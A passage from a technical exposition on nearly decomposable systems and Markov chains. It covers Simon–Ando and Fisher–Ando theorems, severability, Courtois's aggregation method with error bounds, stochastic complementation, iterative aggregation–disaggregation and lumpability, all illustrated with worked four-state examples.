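An example with two blocks of one variable each explains why the strong links do so little harm. At each step, a keeps 0.9 of its value, b keeps 0.5 of its own, half the value of a is added to b, and a fraction r of the value of b is added to a. The eigenvalues then satisfy

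(λ − 0.9)(λ − 0.5) = 0.5r.

If r is zero, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, the same as without any link. If r is 0.002, they are 0.902 and 0.498. If r is 0.5, they are 1.24 and 0.16, and the system grows without limit. A link can change the system's speeds only if it is part of a loop, so a strong link in one direction is harmless if the return link is weak enough.

"Weak enough" can be a stricter condition here than in Simon and Ando's case. If a and b both kept 0.9 of their value, a return link of 0.002 would move the eigenvalues to 0.9 ± 0.032, a shift 16 times the size of the link. With links of 0.002 in both directions, the shift would be only 0.002. The extended theorem still holds because the shift disappears as r goes to zero. But feedback must be much weaker when the blocks have similar speeds.

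Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, presented both results to social scientists as a defence of reasoning with "other things being equal". An analyst who reasons this way may take outside variables as given when they respond to the system under study, or leave out variables that affect it. Simon and Ando's theorem covers both errors when the links are weak in both directions. If outside variables strongly affect the system, the analyst has to include them, but under the extended theorem can still take them as given if they respond only weakly to the system.

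One of Fisher and Ando's examples is a set of arms races, modelled in the style of Lewis Fry Richardson. Each country's stock of arms depends on the past stocks of its rivals. The races are numbered, and stocks in one race may also depend on stocks in a lower-numbered one. If even one country has a strong link of this kind, the system is one-way. Well before the whole system settles, the stocks within each race move in proportion to each other, so one index per race is enough to study how the races affect each other.

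Their broadest example is the division of science into disciplines, each of which takes as given what another one studies. They argue that research within a discipline can still be valid even though "the real world is not so neatly divided as the academic one". This argument holds only if the links are weak enough for the accuracy required. Whether politics, for example, responds weakly enough to the economy has to be measured. The argument covers the values of the variables themselves in the short run, but only their proportions within a block in the long run.

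### Blocks with different speeds

Time-scale separation has to hold for all blocks at once. Yu and colleagues give an example in which this is impossible, although each block is well separated from its surroundings. As a numerical illustration, suppose the two states of one block exchange 0.1 of their probability per step, and one of them sends 0.001 outside. In a second block, the exchange is 0.00001 and the loss is 0.0000001.

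The first block has a relaxation time of about 5 steps and retains its probability for about 2,000. The second has a relaxation time of about 50,000 steps and retains its probability for about 20 million. Each block settles 400 times faster than it empties, but the first empties long before the second settles, so no single pair of T₁ and T₂ works for both.

Their remedy is severability, the score they used on the power grid, which judges one group of states at a time. Let C be a group of k states and let Q be the part of P that describes jumps within C. For a walker who starts at a random state of C, the retention after t steps is

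ρ(C, t) = (1/k) × the sum of all entries of Qᵗ.

For the mixing μ, scale each row of Qᵗ to add up to 1. The scaled row rᵢ is the distribution of a walker who started in state i and has not left C. If r̄ is the average of these rows, then

μ(C, t) = 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ ‖r̄ − rᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is half the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Severability is the average of the two:

σ(C, t) = (ρ(C, t) + μ(C, t)) / 2.

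The original block A reaches its highest severability, 0.986, after two steps, when its retention is 0.975 and its mixing is 0.997. The slow version never exceeds 0.75, the severability of any pair of states at time 0, before anything has mixed or left. After 100 steps its mixing has risen to 0.92, but its retention has dropped to 0.44.

The theorem that goes with the score treats C as a box with an inflow u and an outflow y. If R contains the probabilities of jumping from C to each outside state, then

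x(t+1) = x(t)Q + u(t), y(t) = x(t)R.

One can set the outflow to zero up to any chosen time T. For a description that is valid at all times, one can instead replace C with a single state that keeps a fraction λ of its contents at each step and sends the rest out in fixed proportions. Here λ, which Courtois calls cohesiveness, is the largest eigenvalue of Q. In both cases the error in the response to a unit of inflow, added up over the period the description covers, is at most a constant times 1 − σ(T). The constant depends on the number of states in C but not on T or the entries of P. The best T is therefore the time at which severability peaks.

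The single state works even at times before the group has mixed. In the slow block of the two-speed example, probability enters through one state and leaves through the other. It has to spread across the block before leaving, but in the single-state model some of it leaves immediately. Spreading takes about 50,000 steps, and the block loses so little probability in that time that the total error is only about 0.0025 of the probability that entered.

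### Tests on networks

The power-grid simulation described earlier tested this theorem. Yu and colleagues collapsed the copy, which had a severability of 0.807, with little effect on the other nodes. Collapsing the arbitrary part, which had a severability of 0.646, produced large discrepancies.

The researchers chose starting phases that matched within a component, so the simulation tested whether a settled group stays together and showed little about how it settles. The agreement was also better than one would expect from the theorem alone, because a score of 0.807 gives an error bound of 0.193 times a constant that may be large for a group of more than twenty nodes. The difference between the scores was informative here, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold for an acceptable score.

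Another test network had parts with very different speeds. It joined five tightly connected groups of five nodes to a looser network of 50 nodes. At t = 2, the search found the groups of five but not the looser network. At t = 16, it found the looser network, but the five small groups had merged into one group of 25. No single time revealed both the small groups and the looser network. As a control, the researchers ran the search on a square lattice, which has no blocks. The groups it found kept changing with t and did not persist over a range of times.

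Because each group is scored separately, groups can overlap and some states may belong to none. Yu and colleagues showed this in a network of word associations, built from the first word people gave in response to another. For example, 21.4 per cent of participants answered "science" with "biology". At t = 2, the word "nature" belonged to five groups, corresponding to different contexts in which people use it. Three of the words linked to it were orphans, meaning that any group containing one of them scored higher without it.

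The theorem justifies replacing any one of the five groups with a single state, but not all five at once, because that would count "nature" five times. Simon and Ando's blocks cover each state exactly once, which allows their aggregate variables to form a complete smaller system.

### Nonlinear systems

The severability scores for the power grid came from a linear approximation. The power flowing along a line depends on the sine of the phase difference between its ends. For small differences the sine is almost equal to the angle, so replacing the sine with the angle gives a linear rule of the same kind as the one for heat in a building. The true flow is 4 per cent less than this rule predicts at half a radian, and a third less at one and a half radians.

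Linearising preserves how small disturbances around an equilibrium behave, including which of them fade and how fast. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the nonlinear system and its linear approximation are the same up to a change of variables near any equilibrium where every mode either grows or fades. But this change of variables may mix variables from different blocks, and the theorem does not cover other equilibria or large disturbances.

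Fisher and Ando noted in 1962 that their two theorems were strictly known to hold only for linear systems, with a first exception in a forthcoming paper. In that paper, *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar results for the eventual behaviour of prices in a class of nonlinear models. Constant returns to scale means that doubling all inputs doubles the output.

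Singular perturbation theory offers a more general approach. It separates the variables into fast ones, z, and slow ones, y:

dz/dt = f(z, y), dy/dt = εg(z, y).

In a nearly decomposable system, z describes the differences inside blocks and y describes the aggregates. If y is fixed, z settles at a value z̄(y). Substituting this value into the second equation gives dy/dt = εg(z̄(y), y), which contains only the aggregates. Tikhonov's theorem states conditions under which this reduced equation is a good approximation. The slow variables don't have to be near an equilibrium, so the method can work even when they change by large amounts.

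*Weak connections, time scales, and aggregation of nonlinear systems* (Peponides and Kokotovic, 1983) used this method to extend Simon's linear results to weakly connected nonlinear subsystems. It required each subsystem to have a continuous range of equilibria, as an isolated room does because it can settle at any temperature. The slow variable is the subsystem's position within that range. In a linear chain, the eigenvalue 1 of each isolated block plays the same role as the range of equilibria.

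Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Time scale modeling for consensus in sparse directed networks with time-varying topologies* (2016) derives the same separation of time scales for directed networks whose links change over time. The plain average of an isolated cluster is no longer constant in such a network, so the aggregate has to be a weighted average with changing weights. *Singular-Perturbations-Based Analysis of Dynamic Consensus in Directed Networks of Heterogeneous Nonlinear Systems* (2022) adapts the theory to systems that can settle into either an equilibrium or a repeating cycle.

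These results mostly hold for "small enough" ε, like the original theorem. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, give an explicit limit. They assume that the fast and slow parts are contracting, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially wherever they start. In the simplest case, their limit is

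ε꜀ = β₁ / (α₁ + α₂α₃/β₂).

Here β₁ and β₂ are the contraction rates of the fast and slow parts, with β₂ measured in slow time. The constant α₁ bounds how strongly the internal differences disturb themselves through the weak links, α₂ bounds how strongly the aggregates disturb those differences, and α₃ bounds how strongly the differences disturb the aggregates. The limit is higher when the blocks are fast and lower when the differences and aggregates strongly disturb each other. When ε is below the limit, both the internal differences and the error in the aggregates remain of order ε after an initial period.

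The paper's example is a building with two floors of two rooms each. The heat flow between rooms on the same floor is x + ½ sin x for a temperature difference x. One of the two connections between the floors follows the same rule. The other is an air conditioner with swapped thermostats, which pumps heat towards the warmer room at half the rate this rule gives. The constants on the right of the formula are α₁ = 0.354, α₂ = 0.75, α₃ = 0.707, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.25, which give a limit of about 0.20.

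The reduced equation predicts that the temperature difference between the floors always fades, whatever the value of ε, because the normal connection outweighs the faulty one. Simulations from random starting temperatures matched this prediction at half the limit. At two and a half times the limit, the building had several equilibria that the reduced equation did not predict, and at five times the limit it was often unstable. Since the limit is only a sufficient condition, a system somewhat above it may still behave as the reduced equation predicts.

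Bousquet and Slotine also qualify Simon's statement that blocks affect each other "in an aggregate way". In general, every variable in a settled block can influence other blocks separately, through its own settled value. Weak links alone don't ensure that only a group total or average matters; the links must also have a suitable pattern. Their analysis does allow averaging over time, so the fast variables may keep fluctuating as long as their averages over a short period stay close to the settled values.

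## Courtois's method for computing with aggregates, and its error

Finding the long-run equilibrium of a Markov chain with n states means solving n linear equations, and a model of a computer system can easily have thousands of states. Simon and Ando's theorem makes a shortcut possible, because the proportions inside each block stay close to those of the isolated block. Courtois used this result to develop a procedure that works on one block at a time, and later analysed its error.

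### The procedure

1. Choose the blocks so that the links between them are weak.
2. Close each block. Return the probability that each state sends outside to some state of the same block, so that every row adds up to 1 again.
3. Find the internal equilibrium of each closed block, which gives every state i a share qᵢ of its block.
4. Average the outgoing probabilities using those shares. The aggregate rate from block I to block J is the sum of qᵢpᵢⱼ over all states i in I and j in J.
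5. Solve the aggregate system, which has one variable per block, for the long-run total of each block.
6. Multiply back. The estimate for a state is its block's total times its share of the block.

In the four-state example, the closed blocks have the internal equilibria (2/3, 1/3) and (3/8, 5/8), so the aggregate rates are 1/3 × 0.03 = 0.01 from A to B and 5/8 × 0.016 = 0.01 from B to A. Because these rates are equal, each block gets half of the probability, and multiplying each internal equilibrium by 1/2 gives the estimates in the table.

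| State | Estimate | Exact | Exact, with both links halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3409 | 0.3372 |
| 2 | 0.1667 | 0.1623 | 0.1645 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.1924 | 0.1900 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.3044 | 0.3084 |

Halving the links to 0.015 and 0.008 leaves the estimate unchanged, because the closed blocks are the same and the aggregate rates are still equal, at 0.005 each way. But the exact equilibrium moves about halfway towards the estimate, and the largest error drops from 0.0081 to 0.0041. With links a tenth as strong as the originals, the largest error is 0.0008.

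Four states are easy to solve directly, but the method greatly reduces the work for larger systems. Solving n equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of n³ operations. A full system of 10,000 states therefore takes about 10¹² operations, while a hundred blocks of 100 states, plus one aggregate system of 100 variables, take about 10⁸.

### Where the error comes from

The error in the example comes from closing the blocks. Suppose state 1 of a two-state block sends a fraction a of its probability to state 2, while state 2 sends a fraction b back and a fraction ε out of the block. Suppose also that whatever leaves the block eventually returns through state 1. In the long run, the flow into state 2 equals the flow out of it, so state 2's share of the block is

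a / (a + b + ε).

In the closed block, its share is a / (a + b), so the estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + ε/(a + b). Since a + b = 1 − λ, where λ is the second eigenvalue of the closed block, the relative error is exactly ε/(1 − λ). This is the ratio of speeds used earlier to judge whether links were weak.

For block A, this gives 0.03/0.9, or 3.3 per cent. The same argument for state 4 gives 0.016/0.8, or 2 per cent. In the slow version of block A, 1 − λ is only 0.01, and the estimate for state 2's share is four times too large.

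There is no such simple formula for larger blocks, but the error behaves similarly. Truffet notes in *Near Complete Decomposability* (1997) that it is of order ε, so it shrinks in proportion to the coupling once the links are weak enough. In Courtois's 1975 analysis, the constant of proportionality depends on both the blocks' indecomposability and their conditioning, meaning how much their equilibria move when their entries change slightly. He also derived a procedure for estimates in ε². In *Decomposability* (1977), Courtois extended the error analysis to several levels of aggregation and added a bound that one can calculate after obtaining the approximate solution.

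Courtois and Louchard (1976), in *Approximation of eigencharacteristics in nearly-completely decomposable stochastic systems*, asked the same question about eigenvalues and modes, which determine how fast the system approaches equilibrium. In the example, the slow eigenvalue is 0.98 in the aggregate system and 0.98006 in the full chain. When both links are halved, these become 0.99 and 0.990015. Halving the links divides this error by four, so in this example the method is more accurate about the speed of the slow exchange than about the equilibrium.

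### Cohesiveness as a test

The procedure does not include a way to check a proposed set of blocks. Courtois's test uses cohesiveness, the long-run probability that a chain still in a block stays there for one more step. It is the average of the probabilities of staying from each state, weighted by the long-run distribution of a chain that has not yet left the block. In block A, the chain never leaves directly from state 1, and from state 2 it stays in the block with probability 0.97. The weights are 0.674 and 0.326, so the cohesiveness is 0.990. If the cohesiveness is close enough to 1 and none of the weights is tiny, the probability of staying is close to 1 from every state, so ε is small. Conversely, a small ε guarantees a high cohesiveness, because an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

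The converse gives a test that requires no eigenvalues. For each state, the test uses the sum of the entries in its row that lie inside the block. Courtois requires the smallest of these sums to be much larger than the amount by which it falls short of 1. In the example, the smallest sum is 0.97, which falls short of 1 by 0.03.

The requirement about tiny weights matters. Suppose state 1 of a block moves to state 2 with probability 0.001, while state 2 leaves the block half of the time and otherwise returns to state 1. The cohesiveness is 0.9995 because the chain is rarely in state 2. If the chain always re-enters the block through state 1, state 2's true share of the block is about 0.001. Closing the block by adding state 2's exit probability to its probability of staying put gives a share of about 0.002, so the aggregate rate out of the block is twice what it should be. The test on rows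 catches this, because state 2's row sum is only 0.5. High cohesiveness means that the chain rarely leaves the block, but it doesn't guarantee that the procedure will estimate the exit rate accurately.

Conversely, ε can make a block look less stable than it is. Tifenbach (2011), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, notes that a chain stays in its block for s steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ˢ. For block A, this guarantees only a 54 per cent chance of staying for 20 steps. A chain that has already been in the block for a long time has an 82 per cent chance of staying for another 20, because it spends only about a third of its time in the state with the outside link.

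### Finding the blocks

The blocks are often known from the way the system is built, as with the rooms of a building. When they are not, the simplest method is to ignore all links below some threshold and group the states that the remaining links connect. In the four-state example, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.3 gives the right blocks. In the version with the slow block, the same thresholds put states 1 and 2 in separate blocks, which was one of the remedies for that chain. Because this method considers each link separately, it can miss many weak links that add up to a large total. After grouping the states, one should still add up each state's links to states outside its block.

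Pekergin, Dayar and Alparslan (2005), in *Componentwise bounds for nearly completely decomposable Markov chains using stochastic comparison*, let the user set a parameter for how decomposable the chain must be. They also prefer blocks of similar size. A single block with nearly all the states would satisfy almost any requirement on the links between blocks, but it would take nearly as much work to solve as the whole chain.

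Another approach uses eigenvectors. The number of eigenvalues close to 1 suggests how many blocks there are, and the columns u that belong to them have nearly equal entries within each block. For the eigenvalue 0.980 in the example, the column is

(1, 0.934, −1.016, −0.976),

so the signs alone separate states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. With more blocks, one compares several such columns at once. Tifenbach surveys methods of this kind, along with a related one based on singular values.

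Tifenbach's own algorithms reduce the chain step by step to fewer states instead of starting from eigenvectors. The reduction preserves many of the chain's algebraic properties, and the algorithms identify the blocks from the result. *A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains. I* presents such an algorithm for reversible chains, which look the same when run backwards in time. Tifenbach tried his algorithms on a model of the pentane molecule and on a collaboration network. He also listed chains they are unlikely to analyse correctly, including some built from paths and cycles.

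### A time-sharing computer

In Courtois's general model of a computer, a fixed number of programs move between resources such as the processor and the storage devices, queueing wherever a resource is busy. A state of the model is the number of programs at each resource. With 20 programs and five resources, the model already has 10,626 states.

Suppose programs move often among the fast resources and only rarely to or from the slowest one. All states with the same number of programs at the slowest resource then form a block. Within a block, the fast resources settle into an equilibrium before that number changes, so they can be treated as one combined resource whose speed depends on how many programs it holds. Repeating this step for the next slowest resource, and so on, produces a hierarchy in which every level is an ordinary single-server queue.

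Courtois argued that computer memory has this structure almost by necessity. It consists of levels, from a small, fast one that the processor uses directly to large, slow ones. When a program needs information from a slower level, the machine copies a fixed-size block containing it, called a page, to the fast level. For the levels to form a hierarchy of aggregates, programs must need the slower levels much less often than the faster ones. Designers aim for this because frequent use of the slow levels would make the average access time much longer. Programs also show locality, meaning that at any moment they mostly use a small part of their information, and which part they use changes slowly. A page just copied to the fast level is therefore likely to be used several times.

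He then calculated the behaviour of a hypothetical machine, using data on the users and programs of a real time-sharing system, the Q-32. The fast memory holds 48 pages, divided equally among the programs in it. The slower memory is a rotating device that turns once every 20 milliseconds. Each program uses up to 20 pages and needs an average of 1.39 seconds of processor time. Users wait an average of 32 seconds after receiving a result before making the next request. Page transfers are so much faster than users' requests that the memory and processor reach equilibrium between one request and the next, as long as the number of terminals stays far below a few hundred. The aggregate variable is the congestion, the number of programs waiting or running.

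With more programs in the fast memory, at least one is more likely to be ready when the others are waiting for pages. But each program has less memory, so all of them need page transfers more often. For 20 terminals, the table gives the memory each program has when the fast memory holds as many programs as the limit allows, and the average congestion under that limit.

| Maximum number of programs in fast memory | Room for each program (pages) | Average congestion |
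|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 7.49 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 4 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 19.1 |

Without an effective limit, nearly all 20 users are waiting at once. Most of the machine's work is moving pages, a condition known as thrashing. Peter Denning had analysed its causes in 1968. Courtois's aggregate model added the conditions under which thrashing occurs, in terms of user load as well as page traffic.

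At the aggregate level, the congestion n depends on how fast requests arrive and how fast programs finish. With N terminals, new requests arrive at a rate proportional to N − n, because a waiting user can't make another request. The rate at which programs finish first rises with n and then falls as they compete for memory, until the limit on programs in memory stops the decline. The two rates can be equal at up to three values of n. When there are three, the congestion is stable around the lowest and the highest, because if it rises a little, programs finish faster than new ones arrive and it falls back. Around the middle value, a small increase makes programs finish more slowly than new ones arrive, so the congestion keeps rising.

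With 20 terminals and at most three programs in memory, the middle value is about 3, and the equilibrium distribution dips there, between two peaks. Courtois conjectured that such a machine would move back and forth between low and high congestion. He defined the saturation point as the number of terminals beyond which the two higher values appear. Past this point, the average response time rises sharply because congestion can settle at the higher stable value.

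These calculations use simplified assumptions, such as exponentially distributed user reaction times, and are not measurements of a working computer. They do show that the aggregate variable can behave in more complicated ways than in the linear examples. The rule for the full set of state probabilities is linear, but the rate at which programs finish depends nonlinearly on congestion. Solving the memory and processor separately for each number of programs gives this dependence.

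### Levels of memory and levels of software

Courtois suspected that the same conditions explain how to organise software. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had built an operating system, THE, as a sequence of levels. Each level hides some detail of the hardware from the levels above. The lowest shares out the processor, so that each process can run as though it had a processor of its own. The next hides the difference between the core memory and the slower magnetic drum, so that programs can refer to information by name, wherever it is stored.

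The levels can be hard to order, because each level can use only the simplifications that lower ones provide. If the program that manages the drum relies on the shared processor, the program that shares out the processor can't rely on the drum being managed.

Courtois proposed two conditions for placing one resource below another. It should be more convenient to use the lower resource in programming the higher one than the reverse, and using the lower resource this way should not make the higher one inefficient. He expected programs to use convenient resources often, so the first condition favours putting frequently used resources at the bottom. The second favours putting fast resources there, because a program that controls a device has to keep up with it. The bottom levels should therefore be the fastest and the most frequently used, as near-decomposability also requires in his queueing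 model.

If this is right, a designer can calculate the performance of the lower levels before the upper ones exist, and use the results to decide what to build next. Courtois called it a conjecture, and the argument depends on convenient services being used frequently. But a service that programs rarely need, such as error recovery, may still be very convenient to have at a low level. Courtois returned to the subject in the last chapter of his 1977 book.

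### Guaranteed bounds

An error of order ε is small when ε is small, but the order alone doesn't determine how far the true value can be from an estimate of 0.333. One way to find out is to consider every possible way of closing a block.

In block A, state 2 loses 0.03 of its probability to the outside, and all of it eventually comes back to state 1 or state 2. State 1's share of the block's probability would be 67.7 per cent if all of it returned to state 1 and 66.7 per cent if all of it returned to state 2, so the true share must lie between these figures, whatever the rest of the system looks like. By the same argument, state 3 has between 37.5 and 38.7 per cent of block B. These ranges give an aggregate rate from A to B between 0.00968 and 0.01, and a rate back between 0.00980 and 0.01. Block A's total probability is therefore between 0.495 and 0.508, and state 1's long-run probability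 is between 0.330 and 0.344. The exact value for state 1 is 0.341.

In a larger block, the true proportions are always a weighted average of the proportions found by returning all the missing probability to a single state. Calculating these proportions requires solving one problem for each state of the block. Courtois and Semal (1984) developed bounds for nearly decomposable chains in *Bounds for the positive eigenvectors of nonnegative matrices*, and Pekergin and colleagues describe these bounds as the best possible.

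Truffet's method solves fewer systems of equations but gives looser bounds. It numbers the states of a block and constructs an upper and a lower comparison chain. For every j, the probability of being in state j or higher is at least as large in the upper chain as in the true chain, and at most as large in the lower chain. Subtracting these cumulative probabilities gives upper and lower bounds for each state. In the four-state example, the comparison chains give the same ranges for the shares as before, because each block has only two states.

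The order in which the states are numbered affects how tight the bounds are, so Pekergin and colleagues added a rule for reordering the states. They also improved the final subtraction and, as far as they knew, were the first to test an algorithm of this type on applications. The algorithm was useful for one model of mobile communications but did poorly on another.

All of these bounds assume that the entries of P are known exactly. *Error Bounds on an Approximation to the Dominant Eigenvector* covers the case where only an upper and a lower limit for each entry are known. The error in the equilibrium must then satisfy a set of linear constraints, and linear programming finds its largest and smallest possible values.

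### Following what leaves a block

Since the error comes from guessing where the outgoing probability returns, one can remove it by working out the answer. The result is the block's stochastic complement, in which every departure leads straight to the state of return. Meyer (1989), in *Stochastic complementation, uncoupling Markov chains, and the theory of nearly reducible systems*, made it the basis of a theory of nearly decomposable chains. If B stands for everything outside block A, the complement of A is

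S = P(A,A) + P(A,B) (I − P(B,B))⁻¹ P(B,A),

where P(A,B) is the part of P with the jumps from A to B, and I is the identity matrix. The formula adds each direct jump inside A to all the ways of leaving A, wandering around outside for any number of steps and coming back. The entries of the inverse are the average numbers of visits to each outside state during such an excursion. A chain that enters block B through state 3, for example, visits state 3 on average 39.5 times and state 4 62.5 times before it leaves.

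Using the complements instead of the closed blocks changes the aggregate rates in the example to 0.00968 from A to B and 0.00980 from B to A. The totals are then 0.503 and 0.497, and multiplying each total by the proportions inside its block gives the exact equilibrium. This works for any division of the states into blocks, even if the links between blocks are strong. Weak links only ensure that a closed block is a good substitute for its complement. The method is also exact only for the long-run equilibrium. Before that, the proportions inside a block may differ from their final values, which makes the aggregate rates slightly wrong.

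Computing the complement of a block involves inverting a matrix for all the states outside that block. For a chain of 10,000 states in a hundred equal blocks, that matrix covers 9,900 states. Pekergin and colleagues warn that inverting it may take too much computation. Inverting it also defeats the purpose of working on one block at a time.

Weak links also make the calculation sensitive to rounding. The inverse for block B requires dividing by 0.158 − 0.150 = 0.008, so a small relative error in 0.158 becomes about 20 times larger in the difference. With links ten times weaker, it becomes nearly 200 times larger. *A Revised Stochastic Complementation Algorithm for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* presents a version of the method designed to stay accurate on such problems, with an error analysis and numerical tests.

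### Repeating the procedure

One can improve Courtois's estimate instead of calculating the complements. The simplest way is to multiply the estimate by P repeatedly until it stops changing. This is slow for a nearly decomposable chain, because each multiplication shrinks the slow modes very little. In the four-state example, each further decimal place takes about 114 multiplications, and with links ten times weaker it takes more than a thousand.

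Iterative aggregation–disaggregation avoids this by alternating between two calculations. The first uses the current estimate to find how much probability flows into each block from outside and where it enters, then solves the block's equations with that inflow to correct the proportions inside the block. The second uses the new proportions to recalculate the aggregate rates and the block totals, as in steps 4 to 6 of Courtois's procedure.

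The four-state chain is too easy a test because probability always enters block A through state 1 and block B through state 3, so a single round gives the exact answer. Suppose state 1 also sends 0.01 of its probability to state 4, and state 3 sends 0.01 to state 2. The coupling is still 0.03 and the closed blocks are the same, but probability can now enter each block through either of its states.

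| State | Courtois's estimate | After one round | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30137 | 0.30483 | 0.30477 |
| 2 | 0.15068 | 0.14840 | 0.14843 |
| 3 | 0.20548 | 0.20800 | 0.20801 |
| 4 | 0.34247 | 0.33877 | 0.33878 |

One round reduces the largest error from 0.0037 to about 0.00005. Stewart, Stewart and McAllister prove that, under certain regularity conditions, each round of a method of this type multiplies the error by a factor proportional to the coupling. Weaker links therefore make the method faster, whereas they make repeated multiplication by P slower.

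The attainable accuracy also depends on how accurately one knows P. According to standard theory, the equilibrium of a nearly decomposable chain is very sensitive to small changes in the entries of P. Barlow, in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods*, shows that a theory that accounts for the chain's structure usually predicts much less sensitivity, and that iterative aggregation–disaggregation can achieve the corresponding accuracy if stopped at the right point.

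The four-state chain suggests how both can be true. In the version with links of 0.003 and 0.0016, raising the link from state 4 by 0.001 increases block A's long-run total by 12 percentage points, but 0.001 is more than half of that link's strength. Raising the link by 1 per cent of its value increases the total by only a quarter of a percentage point, about the same as in the original chain. The weak links therefore have to be measured with a small relative error, even though they are tiny compared with the links inside the blocks.

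## Exact aggregation without weak links: lumpable systems

Courtois's procedure requires an estimate of the proportions inside each block, because states in the same block can have different links to other blocks. If every state in a block sends the same total probability to each other block, those proportions don't affect the block totals. One can then follow the totals exactly, even when the links between blocks are strong.

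### Blocks whose states all have the same effect outside

A division of the states into blocks is lumpable when, for any two blocks I and J, every state in I has the same total probability of moving to J in one step. The individual probabilities in this total may differ between states in I. The following chain is lumpable with the blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}.

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | total to A | total to B |
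|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **from 2** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **from 3** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **from 4** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The coupling is 0.5, so this chain is nowhere near decomposable. At each step, block A sends out half of its probability and block B sends out 40 per cent. Yet if a and b are the two block totals, they obey a rule of their own:

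a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.4b(t), b(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.6b(t).

Block A's total probability is 0.5 after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.445 after three, approaching 4/9, whether the chain starts in state 1 or state 2. But the split within the block depends on the starting state. After two steps, state 1 has 69 per cent of block A's probability if the chain started there, and 29 per cent if it started in state 2.

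The time scales are also the reverse of those in Simon and Ando's theorem, because some of the detail inside the blocks lasts longer than the changes in their totals. The difference between the totals and their final values shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), which moves probability around inside the blocks without changing their totals, has the eigenvalue −0.6, so it changes sign at each step and keeps 60 per cent of its size.

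Lumpability depends on the choice of blocks. With the blocks {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the same chain is not lumpable, because the probability of staying in the first block is 0.6 from state 1 but 0.5 from state 3. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, expect only a small percentage of the chains in real applications to be lumpable. Those that are lumpable often have some symmetry. If a workshop has ten identical machines that fail and recover independently, a full description has 1,024 states, one for each combination of working and broken machines. These states can be lumped exactly by the number of broken machines, which has only 11 possible values, because the probabilities of how that number changes don't depend on which machines are broken.

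### The matrix condition

Let V be a table with one row per state and one column per block, with a 1 where the state belongs to the block and a 0 elsewhere. The row of block totals is then X(t) = x(t)V. The chain is lumpable if and only if there is a smaller matrix K such that

PV = VK.

Each entry of PV is the total probability of moving from one state to one block. Setting PV equal to VK makes this total the same for all states in a block. Then X(t+1) = x(t)PV = x(t)VK = X(t)K, so the current totals determine the next ones. The condition is also necessary if this rule is to hold for every starting distribution, because starting with certainty in state i gives row i of the equation.

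In 1968, the control theorist Masanao Aoki used a more general form of this condition for linear systems. His aggregates can be any weighted sums of the variables, so V can contain numbers other than 0 and 1. Shpak and colleagues also use this form and write the state as a column.

With such freedom, every linear system has some exact aggregates. If u is a column with Pu = λu, the single number x(t)u is multiplied by λ at each step. In the nearly decomposable four-state chain of the earlier sections, for example, the sum

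x₁ + 0.934x₂ − 1.016x₃ − 0.976x₄

is multiplied by 0.980 at every step, including the first few. The weights are nearly equal within each block, which is why the plain block totals come close to obeying a rule of their own. In the lumpable chain, the column for the eigenvalue 0.1 is (1, 1, −0.8, −0.8), with weights that are exactly equal within each block.

### Two reasons why the detail may not matter

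The nearly decomposable chain is not lumpable, because only one of the two states in each block has a link outside the block. The probability of leaving block A in the first step therefore depends on which of its states the chain starts in.

Spreading the links between blocks evenly would make this chain lumpable as well as nearly decomposable. If states 1 and 2 each had a probability of 0.01 of moving to block B, and states 3 and 4 each had the same probability of moving back, the difference between the two blocks' totals would shrink by exactly 2% at every step, including the first. A chain can have either property, both or neither.

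| Weak links and fast settling? | Same totals from every state? | Example | Does the detail inside a block affect the totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the chain with 0.01 leaving every state | no, because all states have the same effect outside; the blocks also settle quickly |
| yes | no | the original four-state chain | hardly, once the blocks have settled |
| no | yes | the chain with a coupling of 0.5 | no, because all states have the same effect outside |
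| no | no | the four-state chain with the slow block | yes |

In the last of these chains, block A's total depends heavily on which of its two states the chain started in. Either faster settling within the block or equal links from its two states to block B would remove this dependence. If state 1 also sent 0.03 of its probability to block B, block A would lose exactly 3 per cent per step, and its slow internal exchange would no longer matter. Aggregating block B would still depend on its settling quickly, so aggregation can work for different reasons in different blocks of the same system.

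Weak links between groups, with fast settling within them, are therefore sufficient but not necessary for an approximate description by aggregates. If a few aggregates describe a system accurately, that is not by itself evidence that the links between its groups are weak.

Simon's short-run proposition still fails in the strongly coupled chain, because no block behaves independently even for one step. One also can't estimate the separate states from the totals, whereas in a nearly decomposable chain one can do so by multiplying each total by the block's internal equilibrium.

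### An enzyme in three forms

Both reasons appear in Zeigler and Weinberg's *System Theoretic Analysis of Models* (1970), which describes a computer simulation of the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium has more than 3,000 kinds of molecules. Zeigler and Weinberg combined them into a few chemical pools and asked when such a simplification preserves the behaviour of the full system.

Their criterion also covers nonlinear systems. Let τ be the rule that takes the detailed state s to the next one, h the function that replaces a detailed state with its aggregates, and τ′ the rule for the aggregates. The simplification is exact if

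h(τ(s)) = τ′(h(s))

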